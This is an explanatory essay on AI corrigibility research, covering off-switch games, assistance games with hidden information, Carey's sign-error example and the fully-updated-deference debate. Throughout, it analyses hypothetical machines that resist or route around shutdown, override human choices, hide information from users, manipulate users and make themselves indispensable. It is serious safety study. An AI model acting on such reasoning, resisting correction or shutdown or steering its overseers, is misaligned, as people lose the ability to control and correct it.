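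It might help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may have called because she wants money and her cards are good, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence convinced her that she would lose. These opposite motives lead to the same action through different reasoning. A machine could tell them apart by seeing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, if it knew which processes in her brain represented each.

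#### Taking the decision away

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that if a robot can serve an irrational human better by ignoring some of her orders, it may serve her even better by taking control away from her.

In their model, a machine can either leave Alice alone or override her decisions and make her pursue a goal it chooses. If she makes mistakes, the machine gains by overriding her even if it keeps her goal the same, because she then pursues that goal perfectly. It may gain even if she makes no mistakes. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10. The machine could instead make her pursue something very easy to get, which would be worth 500 if it counted as what she really wants but only 6 by her original preferences. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that it does count, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6, or about 10.9. The machine would then learn little from whether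 she pressed the switch, because it would have determined her choice itself.

### When the human sees less than the machine

In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant about the hotel. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't.

In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code is legacy, which works on 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

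| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A user with version 1.0 doesn't know which type of code it is, and running it is worth −1 on average, so she says no. With version 2.0, running the code is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. She has version 2.0 half the time, so the average result is 1.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. When asked, the user still says no with version 1.0 and yes with version 2.0. The average result is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking the user, even though they share the same goal and she is perfectly rational.

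The reason is that when the user says no, she is judging an average of two types of code, one of which would crash her computer, rather than the code the assistant actually has. If the assistant has legacy code, it knows her refusal would be based on a danger that doesn't exist.

If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best policies if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything the machine knows. But a little communication can make matters worse. In some games, a machine that always asks will almost never ask once a single message is added to its vocabulary.

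#### Why informing the human can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that a machine can defer less as the human learns more, though one might expect the opposite. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

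Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant's best policy is to ask every time. She says yes if the version is 2.0 and no otherwise, and the average result is 1. If the assistant ran code A without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

Now suppose the user can see the full version number. If the assistant always asks, she also says yes on version 1.1, because the code is worth 0.5 there on average, and the average result rises to 7/6. Code A now runs on version 1.1 whether or not the assistant asks, so running it without asking changes the result only on version 1.0, where it gains 1. The best policy is now to run code A immediately and ask only about code B, for an average of 4/3. Both sides are better off when the user knows more, and the assistant asks half as often.

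It is less clear how much this should worry anyone, because the assistant bypasses the user only when doing so improves the average result for her. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people want. If the user also cares about having the final say and the payoffs leave that out, the policy with the highest average payoff isn't the best one for her. The researchers don't know how common such cases are outside their examples, and their games last only one round.

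They also consider a user who doesn't realise that being asked is itself a clue about the code. Giving this user more information can lead to worse results, so a machine trying to help her may have a reason to withhold it.

### Interfering with what the human sees

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) examine when a helpful machine would interfere with what a human observes. By their definition, a machine interferes if it picks an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on everything else.

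A machine provably never needs to interfere with what the human observes if it has no private information and the human plays her part in the best joint strategy. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote computer, with a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If she can't tell whether it worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average result is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though the user may then learn that the installation failed.

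This changes if the machine knows something that it can't tell her. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. If five are available and two are compatible, she has a 40% chance of picking one that works. If the assistant hides the other three, any version she picks will work. A user who knows how the assistant behaves learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint strategy in which the machine's overall policy does not interfere, even if some of its individual actions would count as interference on their own.

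A machine might also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that both have ordinary processors, but the assistant will later need to know whether she prefers ordinary processors or graphics chips. It can alter the display so that one computer seems to have graphics chips, then see which one she picks. If she knew the assistant's strategy, she could allow for the chance that the display was false, and her beliefs would be less certain but not systematically wrong. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception, although a user who simply trusts the display would still believe something false.

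The third motive is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she does better on average with the summary.

| What the assistant shows | The choice as she sees it | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average result |
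|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 or 0 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 or 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 or 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual's results average 3.86. She does slightly worse with it because she becomes careless when she learns that little is at stake.

Some of these motives disappear if the two can talk. The assistant doesn't have to hide any versions if it can say which ones are compatible, or trick the user into showing which kind of computer she prefers if she can tell it. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because communication takes time and effort, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. In their experiments, a machine that hid products from a user could steer her away from bad ones, but it also destroyed information that only she could have used. The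 machine had a stronger incentive to hide things when it knew more that she didn't.

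## Wrong assumptions and uncertainty that runs out

In most of the models so far, the machine doesn't know what the human wants but is right about almost everything else. In particular, the true goal is always one of those it considers possible. Real designers may fail to include it, and that mistake can make the machine ignore its off switch, even though people need the switch mainly for cases in which designers got something wrong.

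### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game. A machine chooses between a cautious plan, worth 1 to the human, and a bold plan. Half of all people would gain 2 from the bold plan, and the other half would lose 50. Only the human knows which half they belong to, and they tell the machine which plan to choose. In one machine in ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus.

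| | Human likes the bold plan | Human hates the bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 1 | 1 |
| Bold plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Bold plan, according to a faulty machine | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine is uncertain about the human's goal and treats orders as evidence. But it prefers the bold plan whichever half the human belongs to. It also assumes that people give a random order up to 1% of the time, so if the human orders the cautious plan, it dismisses the order as a mistake and carries out the bold one.

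In 5% of cases, a faulty machine meets a human who hates the bold plan, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, because the human gets 2 in half of all cases and 1 in another 45%. The average is −1.05, so people would be better off without the machine.

Carey then lets the human tell the machine to shut down once the bold plan is under way. If the faulty machine can choose whether to comply, it carries on anyway, because it calculates that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54, and being off is worth 0.

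The result is different if the designers hard-code the response, so that the machine stops on command whatever it calculates. The human can now order the cautious plan every time and shut down any machine that starts on the bold one. Working machines deliver 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. (A human who allowed the bold plan whenever they liked it would average 1.45.)

But a hard-coded switch helps only if the machine passes through a point where somebody can use it. Suppose a second route to the bold plan avoids the switch. The faulty machine accounts for the chance that someone will press the switch by mistake. With 54 apparently at stake, it takes the second route to avoid that risk, and the average is negative again.

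Carey tries to remove this incentive by rewarding the machine for being shut down. If the reward is large, even the working machines shut down at once, and the average is 0. If the reward equals what the machine would have gained by carrying on from the switch, a faulty machine stays on the main route, where the human can stop it, as long as it would lose a little by taking the detour. If it would gain a little, perhaps because it could use the switch's parts for something else, it takes the detour.

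#### Leaving room for the error

The faulty machine fails because it gives the error zero probability. Suppose it allowed a 1% chance that its sign was wrong. If the human then ordered the cautious plan, the machine would conclude that there was about a 50% chance that the sign was wrong and the human hated the bold plan. The bold plan would be worth about −11 on average, so the machine would obey.

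So goal uncertainty can cope with a sign error, as long as the designers thought of sign errors. Carey objects that the designers would have to think of everything that might matter. No machine can reason over all possible worlds and goals, so designers will use approximations and shortcuts, any of which may contain a mistake.

Some mistakes also get past the checks meant to catch them. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while it tested whether its model could explain them. Carey imagines a machine with a bug that makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and perform the bad one whenever it chooses for itself. During the trial period, every order looks to the machine like a request for that same action, as its model predicts, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will never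 shut down again, despite having passed a test of its obedience.

Carey doesn't conclude that goal uncertainty is useless. The theorems about deferring hold if the machine's beliefs are right, but people most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong. Carey therefore proposes that shutdown depend on one small module whose code people can verify, and that the machine have no incentive to remove or bypass it. The off-switch game was attractive partly because it seemed to make such a module unnecessary.

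#### Errors in ordinary training data

Designers can also build an error into a machine without mistyping anything, by wrongly assuming that people can rank any two options. Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and the people usually have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that somebody may be unable to compare the two. Alice might find a quiet hotel and a central one good in such different ways that she can't rank them. If Rob makes her choose, she may pick the quiet one today and the central one tomorrow. A machine that assumes everyone can rank everything would interpret her changing choices as mistakes, which would give it less reason to defer to her.

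Benavoli and colleagues also prove a result in favour of goal uncertainty. When the human is fallible, the machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and for shutdown they turn to a design that ranks the shutdown instruction above every other goal.

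### Learning which drug to give

In Carey's game, the machine learns nothing from the human's protest. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a machine that does learn and still won't stop. This machine aims to make everyone as happy as possible but is unsure what happiness is. It has narrowed the possibilities to two: people are happiest on a certain opiate, or on a certain stimulant.

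The machine starts giving people the opiate, and they resist. It takes this as evidence against the opiate and switches to the stimulant. When the programmers try to turn it off so that it will stop drugging people, it resists.

The off-switch formula, min(G, L), shows why. Here the action is to stay on and keep giving people drugs. The machine's two hypotheses differ on which drug to use, but under both, drugging people is better than being off. L, the expected loss that deferring could prevent, is therefore zero, and the machine has no more reason to defer than a machine that is certain of its goal.

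The same is true of Carey's faulty machine, which is unsure how much people will like the bold plan but sure that the plan is better than shutting down. Uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown only if shutdown better serves at least one of the goals it considers possible. Neth worried that people's answers might mislead the machine. Here the answers are accurate, but the machine has no hypothesis that would let it understand them.

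### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives a reason to doubt that a longer list of goals would solve the problem. (A fully updated machine is one that has learned all it expects to learn about its goal.) The article sets out an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the idea that uncertainty about the goal makes a machine accept shutdown. It uses symbols for three possible goals, and the numbers below are only an illustration.

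1. The machine gives each of three goals a one-in-three chance of being the true one. They conflict, so the best plan for one goal scores 100 on that goal and 0 on the other two.
2. It believes that people act on the true goal, whichever that is, and that they would score 70 if it left matters to them.
3. It starts to pursue goal 1 and sees somebody reach for the switch. It concludes that goal 1 is wrong, which leaves goals 2 and 3 equally likely.
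4. If it stays on, it can find out more by watching people, and it expects to identify the true goal 95% of the time.

| What the machine does | Score if goal 2 is true | Score if goal 3 is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with goal 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to goal 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to goal 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Divide its efforts between them | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 70 | 70 | 70 |
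| Avoid shutdown, keep observing, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the fourth premise, the last row would not exist and the machine would shut down, because people know what to achieve, even though they are worse than the machine at achieving it. The more goals remain, the less competent people need to be. With 100 equally likely goals, guessing would score 1 on average, and people would only have to score more than that.

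(This does assume that people would do reasonably well on the goals the machine has in mind. If it thought they must want either paperclips or staples, it would expect to do better by filling the universe with half of each than by leaving things to people, who would make very few of either.)

The last row changes the machine's choice. The reason to leave things to people was that they knew the goal, but the machine can now learn the goal by watching them and then use its greater ability to pursue it. With these numbers, it prefers to stay on whenever it has more than a 70% chance of identifying the true goal.

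The machine can work out today that in a month it will know the goal and have no reason to let people stop it. Letting them stop it today would get it 70 instead of 95, so it resists now, while it is still uncertain.

So far this doesn't harm anyone. If goal 2 or goal 3 is what people want, they get 95 instead of 70. The danger arises if the goal the machine arrives at after seeing all the evidence is far from what people want. According to Arbital, this is likely for any prior that anybody currently knows how to write down. A machine with such a prior would resist shutdown just as one with a fixed bad goal would. It would also resist repairs to the way it learns, since a repaired machine would arrive at a different goal.

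### Three attempts to keep the machine uncertain

#### People who give nothing away

The machine was willing to shut down only because it expected people to pursue whichever of goals 2 and 3 was true. A machine that expects this can find out the goal by seeing which one people pursue. It would have no reason to wait if it believed that watching people could not reveal the goal, but that belief would contradict the expectation that made it willing to shut down.

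Suppose instead that people would do the same thing in either case and still score 70. Then one plan scores 70 on both goals, and the machine could carry it out itself and probably improve on it.

#### Uncertainty that nothing can resolve

Designers could also make the machine uncertain about something it can't learn about from any observation, including observations of people's choices. The machine then has no reason to leave the decision to people, so it acts on the average of its beliefs, as Rob did when it couldn't reach Alice.

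A post on the forum LessWrong, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, suggests looking at a machine's expected information gain instead of its uncertainty. This gain is how far the machine expects its beliefs to change. A machine split evenly between two goals has one bit of uncertainty, whether or not it expects to learn more. Its expected gain is one bit if it expects to find out which goal is right, and zero if it expects to find out nothing. The post also cites a theorem that, for one kind of learning machine, this gain soon falls towards zero.

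#### Believing that one is flawed

People want to stop a faulty machine because they think its conclusions will be wrong even after it has considered everything. It would help if the machine could think so too. Arbital calls this the hard problem of corrigibility. The machine should understand that both it and its way of correcting itself may be flawed, and that it should therefore let people correct it rather than predict their correction and make it itself.

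Knowing about a flaw usually lets one correct for it. Someone whose bathroom scales read two kilos too high subtracts two kilos and trusts the result. In the same way, a machine that learns how its conclusions go wrong will adjust them and act on the adjusted versions. To accept shutdown instead, it would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital compares this belief to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory in which you must choose between two cities, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever one you choose.

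Such a belief is possible in a toy model. Suppose the machine in the table believes there is a 40% chance that its way of learning is broken, in which case observing and then acting would score 0. That option is now worth 0.6 × 95 = 57, so the machine prefers to shut down, which scores 70. It would prefer shutdown at any chance above about 26%.

But this works only if the machine's 40% probability that its learner is broken lasts. If a broken learner would pass half the tests people give it, ten passes in a row lower that probability to less than 0.1%, and the machine resists shutdown again. If a broken learner would pass every test, the probability stays at 40%. The doubt therefore lasts only if it concerns flaws that the machine could never find evidence about but still gives substantial weight.

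Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, agrees that it is easy to write a toy prior that never gives up particular beliefs. But a realistic machine has to become confident about many kinds of things to be useful, and Gillen thinks it would be very hard to make it do so while keeping it uncertain about its goal.

### Russell's replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, covers an argument between Russell and Yudkowsky about the problem. Alexander's example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, and tell it that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks what the colour is, and they say red. It then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

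Russell replied that nobody should build a machine with that prior. The machine is certain that people want paperclips and uncertain only about the colour, so the example is just another case of a machine with a fixed goal not wanting people to switch it off. A machine in an assistance game should start from a weak prior and narrow it gradually. While it has more to learn, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

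Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop being cautious, even while still uncertain, once further evidence was no longer worth gathering. It would then maximise the average of the goals it still considered possible. He expects that, under any rule anyone can state today, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

#### Asking permission to observe

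Russell also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the off-switch theorem should apply to it too. Observing might use up scarce resources or block a railway line, and if so the machine has a reason to ask. Russell saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

This is correct if the machine gives some weight to goals on which observing is worse than being off, because L is then above zero. In the table, the machine gives those goals no weight. Observing and then acting beats shutdown by 25 points on both remaining goals, so the machine gains nothing by asking.

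Russell's reply also treats observing separately from what the machine does afterwards. If the machine will ask again before it acts, an extra month of observation is a small loss for people. Yudkowsky argues that it won't ask after the month. In his view, the observation looks harmless but is the first half of a plan, and people may have to object before they can see the second half.

#### Being nearly right

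The prior may leave out the true goal but include one very close to it. Russell argued that if maximising this other goal gives people at least 99.9% of what they would have got from the right one, they are probably still far better off than they would be on their own. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly argues that a household robot doesn't have to find the best cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

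That is hard to dispute, because Russell measures closeness by results. Astral Codex Ten describes a different case, in which the goal itself is off by 0.1%. A goal that includes 999 of the 1,000 things people need but omits breathable air differs from the right one by only one item. A powerful machine that maximised it would give up all the air for a slight improvement in the other 999. Russell's reply therefore depends on whether small errors in the goal lead to small losses, which is more plausible for a cleaning robot than for a machine that can change the atmosphere.

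#### Moving the problem up a level

Alexander complained that assistance games only move the problem up a level. Designers no longer have to write down human preferences, but they have to write down rules for learning them and get those rules right the first time. Russell compared this to answering a request for the square root of a trillion-digit number by writing an algorithm for square roots. All of computer science moves problems up a level in this sense, and it has made much progress that way.

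Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what people want, but he didn't think this helped with shutdown. People would need to stop the machine only if the rule were flawed, for instance because the programmers left out a line of code, and then the machine wouldn't let them add the missing line.

### Whether resisting would be a mistake

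A different reply is possible, given the numbers in the table. Suppose the true goal is on the machine's list with a reasonable probability, and the machine learns competently. When it judges that shutdown would be bad for people, it is then probably right, and people would lose 25 points by shutting it down. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake about the world, and more capable machines should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, the harm comes from a prior that excludes the true goal, as in Carey's game, and fully updated deference is not a separate problem.

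I. J. Good's theorem about free information supports the same conclusion, since a machine that learns before it acts does better by the true goal as long as that goal is among those it considers possible. One commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that a machine that maximised average utility would prevent people from shutting it down, but argues that such a machine would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would be fine if all the other difficulties went away.

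This reply works only for a machine with a good prior. What counts as a mistake depends partly on the machine's own assumptions about what people want and how they show it. The machine that hands out stimulants might predict everyone's behaviour perfectly and so make no mistake by its own standards, in which case greater ability would not correct it. Competition between developers may also favour getting things done more than holding accurate beliefs about what people want.

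The value of shutdown is also uncertain. The table assumes that after a shutdown people carry on alone and score 70. In practice, they would probably repair the machine and restart it. If the repaired machine would score 98, shutting down is the better choice. But a machine that trusts its own way of learning sees nothing to repair, so the possibility of repair changes its decision only if it already suspects that it is flawed.

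### Thinking of new hypotheses

A machine might not be stuck with the list of goals it started with. Gillen wrote that a machine which only updates on corrections "stops being corrigible after some number of updates". One commenter objected that a good Bayesian never stops updating. If the sun failed to rise in the east for several days, people would change their minds, however many sunrises they had seen.

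The commenter also argued that strong contrary evidence should make a machine look for explanations it hasn't considered. A machine that is sure it understands people, and then gets 30 bits of evidence that they want it switched off, must believe either that a one-in-a-billion coincidence has occurred or, much more plausibly, that its list of explanations is incomplete. Physicists' vast evidence for Newton's mechanics did not rule out relativity, because nearly all of it came from situations in which the two theories agree.

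On this account, people run out of influence only if they keep making demands without good reason. The commenter thinks this is how it should be, and that no rational machine could let people change its mind forever without concluding that they are confused. This view has some merit, because if a machine really did understand human values better than anybody, most people would not want it to obey a criminal who got hold of its controls.

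The commenter is wrong to say that a Bayesian's next update is as likely to be down as up. The average change must be zero, but increases and decreases need not be equally likely. If a machine is 99% sure of something, its confidence could have a 90% chance of rising to 99.9% and a 10% chance of falling to 90.9%. A confident machine can therefore expect to become more confident most of the time.

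The larger difficulty is that Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses already on the list. A machine that invents new goals needs another procedure for that, and somebody has to get that procedure right. The procedure must also work quickly. If the machine believes that people press the switch by mistake one time in 50, and that each mistake is independent, it takes six presses to provide 30 bits of evidence. But a switch has to work the first time, and a machine that resists the first press may prevent anyone from pressing it again.

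### Whether the truth is on the list

Much of this dispute concerns whether somebody has to specify a correct way of learning human values even if the machine is uncertain about its goal. Once the machine has learned all it expects to learn, its uncertainty no longer restrains it, and the result is only as good as its way of learning. Researchers who doubt that anyone will get this right want machines to accept shutdown so that people can survive the error. Fully updated deference is a good argument that goal uncertainty doesn't provide that protection.

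The prospect of full updating is a weaker argument against using goal uncertainty for now, because it may be a long way off, and researchers may improve their models of human judgement as fast as others improve the machines. A machine is also unlikely to be so unsure whether people would mind dying that it kills everyone, so the danger lies in less obvious errors.

Designers could look for such errors by testing the machine and fixing whatever goes wrong. Gillen compares this to testing a new kind of cargo ship on a lake when it will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests will reveal leaks and drag, but the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to prepare the ship for the storm. The machine's equivalent of the storm is helping to run ten large research projects, improving itself along the way and thinking hard about its own aims. Gillen is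 nearly certain that corrigibility achieved through testing alone would not survive this. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining many ways a design could pass every test and fail later, and concedes that this method may exaggerate the risk. Another commenter asked why the machine couldn't notice the problems as they began and report them. Gillen granted that it sometimes could, but expects many of the changes to be too quick or messy to catch.

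Astral Codex Ten attributes the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky to whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's argument holds if the machine's hypotheses about those values include the correct one. If they might not, the machine must be able to act on that possibility by stopping when people's behaviour doesn't fit any goal it can think of.

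Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention a modest version of this. They would expect a robot to lose confidence in its reading of the situation and do nothing if the human in their building game put a block far from all the others, which is extremely unlikely under either design. The robot would not have to know what the human was building to stop. But a single press of a switch is easier to explain away than a misplaced block, because any machine that expects people to slip now and then can treat the press as a mistake, as Carey's faulty machine did.

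## When a shutdown is appropriate, and who judges

A machine that finds a reason to ignore a press of the off switch replaces the human's judgement with its own. Its judgement may be correct, for example that Alice misread a price or that stopping now would leave a patient in the middle of an operation. But if the machine decides which shutdown requests to follow, the switch works only when the machine agrees with the person pressing it.

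*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines both arrangements precisely enough to compare them. A machine is shutdown instructable if it shuts down when it should by following a human who gives good instructions. It is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that is the better outcome, whether or not anyone asks it to.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the model, the machine first does something that may influence the human, such as making an argument or hiding a file. The human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the machine responds. The model treats the machine's response separately from whether the machine ends up off, because it may have jammed its switch earlier or started copies of itself that keep running.

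Let U be the human's utility given what the machine will actually do, U_off what it would be if the machine shut down, and i the information the human has when deciding. A shutdown instructable machine meets three conditions.

- **Obedience:** P(off | do(request)) = 1. After a request, the machine is certain to end up off. The "do" means that we insert the request ourselves, so obedience also covers requests that the human would never have made.
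- **Vigilance:** if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], the human requests shutdown. In words, the human asks the machine to stop whenever, on the information available, letting it continue is worse. Unnecessary requests don't count against the human.
- **The caution condition:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, switching the machine off leaves the human no worse off than a fixed neutral level, which counts as zero.

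Vigilance is a property of the human, but the machine has to ensure that the human is vigilant. A machine that obeys its user but talks them out of every sound objection is therefore not shutdown instructable.

Testers can check obedience fairly directly by inserting a shutdown request, which is the intervention that "do" describes. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds these requests at different points in recorded tasks and examines how models respond. But a machine that passed 1,000 representative tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, and obedience requires a rate of zero.

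### Machines that make themselves indispensable

The caution condition is needed even if the machine obeys and the human is paying attention. Suppose a hospital installs a machine to schedule its staff, and the neutral level is how things were before. Over a year, the machine moves all the patient records into a format that only it can read. The hospital is now at −10, worse off than it was with the old system, but switching the machine off would put the hospital at −50.

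A vigilant administrator won't request shutdown, because the hospital would be at −50 with the machine off and is at −10 with it on. The machine would obey a request but never receives one, so the hospital stays at −10. Only the caution condition rules out this case.

Whether a machine meets the condition depends on the neutral level, which Carey and Everitt let the modeller set by adding a constant to every utility. If zero represents a well-run hospital and the hospital was already at −30 before the machine arrived, even a machine that changes nothing fails the condition. The same machine would pass if zero represented the hospital as the machine found it. Setting the neutral level is therefore a choice of baseline, as in the example of the two drugs.

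### Why the human does not end up worse off

The main result, as Carey (2024) states it in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is that an obedient and cautious machine is guaranteed not to harm a vigilant overseer. "Harm" here means an average utility below the neutral level.

The proof divides the situations the human might face into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than stopping, so the vigilant human requests shutdown, the obedient machine stops, and the human gets U_off. In the second, continuing would be at least as good as stopping, so the human gets at least U_off whether the machine continues or stops. The average result is therefore at least E[U_off], which is zero or more by the caution condition.

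The table gives an example with three equally likely situations.

| Situation | If the machine continues | If it is off | What the human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is going well | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The machine has misunderstood the task | −20 | −1 | −1 |
| There is little to do | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −4 | 0 | 2.3 |

On average, this machine would do harm if left to itself but does good with a vigilant human. The human still loses 1 in one of the three situations.

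The guarantee also holds only on average over whatever the human can't see. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 10% chance of being worth −80, and only the machine knows which. The plan is worth 1 on average, so a vigilant Alice allows it. If the machine told her what it knew, she would stop the plan when it was bad and average 9. So a cautious machine that ensures vigilance can avoid shutdown by withholding information, provided that the plan is no worse than stopping when averaged over what the machine hides. Carey and Everitt write that it can't, but their own definition permits it.

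Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other manipulation remains possible. A machine might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the net effect is still positive. The original definition of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, forbids any attempt to manipulate, whatever good comes with it. Carey and Everitt define their version by behaviour and results, partly because testers can check these without establishing what a machine intends.

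### A chatbot that does the opposite of what it is told

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. If the conversation continues, the half of its users who enjoy it gain 1 and the half who dislike it lose 1. If the chatbot shuts down, every user gets 0.

The chatbot can choose whether to manipulate its users. Manipulation reverses their requests, so people who enjoy the chat ask it to stop and people who dislike it ask it to go on. The chatbot can then do what they ask or do the opposite, which makes four possible policies.

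| Policy | User dislikes the chat | User enjoys the chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks it to stop, it stops: 0 | Asks it to go on, it goes on: 1 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks it to go on, it goes on: −1 | Asks it to stop, it stops: 0 | −0.5 |
| Respect and do the opposite | Asks it to stop, it goes on: −1 | Asks it to go on, it stops: 0 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | Asks it to go on, it stops: 0 | Asks it to stop, it goes on: 1 | 0.5 |

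Carey and Everitt compare the two policies that average 0.5. Both are shutdown aligned because they shut down exactly when they should, but only the chatbot that respects and obeys is shutdown instructable.

The manipulative chatbot that does the opposite of what its users ask fails only on obedience. It passes on vigilance even though all its users ask for the wrong thing, because vigilance requires a request to stop only when what the machine will actually do is worse than stopping, and this chatbot never does anything worse than stopping. A thoroughly confused human can therefore count as vigilant.

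An instructable machine needs constant supervision, and its safety guarantee no longer holds if its user falls asleep. Shutdown alignment has a practical advantage here, because an aligned machine that also meets the caution condition is safe without supervision. However, it has to know when to shut down.

### When judging well requires obeying

Goal uncertainty links the two kinds of machine. If a shutdown aligned machine receives a shutdown request and cannot rule out that stopping is better, then by staying on it risks being on when it should be off. Shutdown alignment allows no such risk, so the machine must decide, by its own judgement, to obey the request.

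Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 generalizes this. Under four conditions, a shutdown aligned machine is also "weakly" shutdown instructable, meaning that it never disobeys a request it actually gets, though it might disobey one that would never arise.

| Condition | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No indiscriminate shutdown | The machine is sometimes on | The machine may be permanently off, and so obedient but useless |
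| (b) Control over shutdown | The machine's decision settles whether it is off | Something else may turn it off when necessary, leaving it free to ignore requests |
| (c) Uncertainty | If the human requests shutdown or isn't vigilant, shutdown might be better | The machine may ignore requests it knows to be mistaken |
| (d) Caution | E[U_off] ≥ 0 | The machine may obey a vigilant human but have made itself indispensable |

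The conclusion is still true without condition (a), because a machine that is always off never disobeys. Condition (a) only excludes this trivial case. Condition (d) is there because the definition of "shutdown instructable" includes it.

Without (b), the conclusion can be false. For example, a machine might have a fuse that cuts the power exactly when continuing would do harm. It could ignore every shutdown request and still be off whenever it should be. It would stay on after a request only when the request was unnecessary, but under the theorem it should obey those requests too.

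The conclusion can also be false without (c). For example, the manipulative chatbot that does the opposite of what it is asked is sometimes on and controls its own shutdown, and switching it off has no downside. But it can infer exactly what the user wants from a reversed request, so when a user who enjoys the chat asks it to stop, it continues.

#### A problem with the proof

The formal version of (c) is much stronger than the one in the table. If there is any chance of a request or a lapse in vigilance, the formal version requires that, whatever the machine observes, shutdown might be better, even when it observes a contented user who has just asked it to go on.

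The proof in the appendix relies on this. It takes a machine that sometimes stays on, picks an observation after which it does so, and applies (c) to that observation. The machine is therefore sometimes on when it should be off, so it isn't shutdown aligned. This means that the only aligned machines that can satisfy the printed conditions are ones that nobody ever asks to stop, so they have no chance to disobey. Even the chatbot that respects and obeys doesn't satisfy (c), because once a user has asked it to go on, its observations rule out stopping as the better choice.

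The idea and the short argument above work with two changes. First, condition (c) should apply only to the observation in question, so that the machine can infer from a request only that stopping might be better now. Second, both (c) and shutdown alignment should compare stopping with staying on, rather than with whatever the machine is going to do. By (b), the machine's decision depends only on what it observes, so if it stays on after a certain request, it also stays on when that request is right.

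The same reasoning explains why the machine needs a vigilant human. When Alice looked at only half of Rob's proposals, there was still a 25% chance that the hotel was bad if she said nothing. A shutdown-aligned Rob can't book a hotel at that risk, so to book anything it has to get her to look at every proposal.

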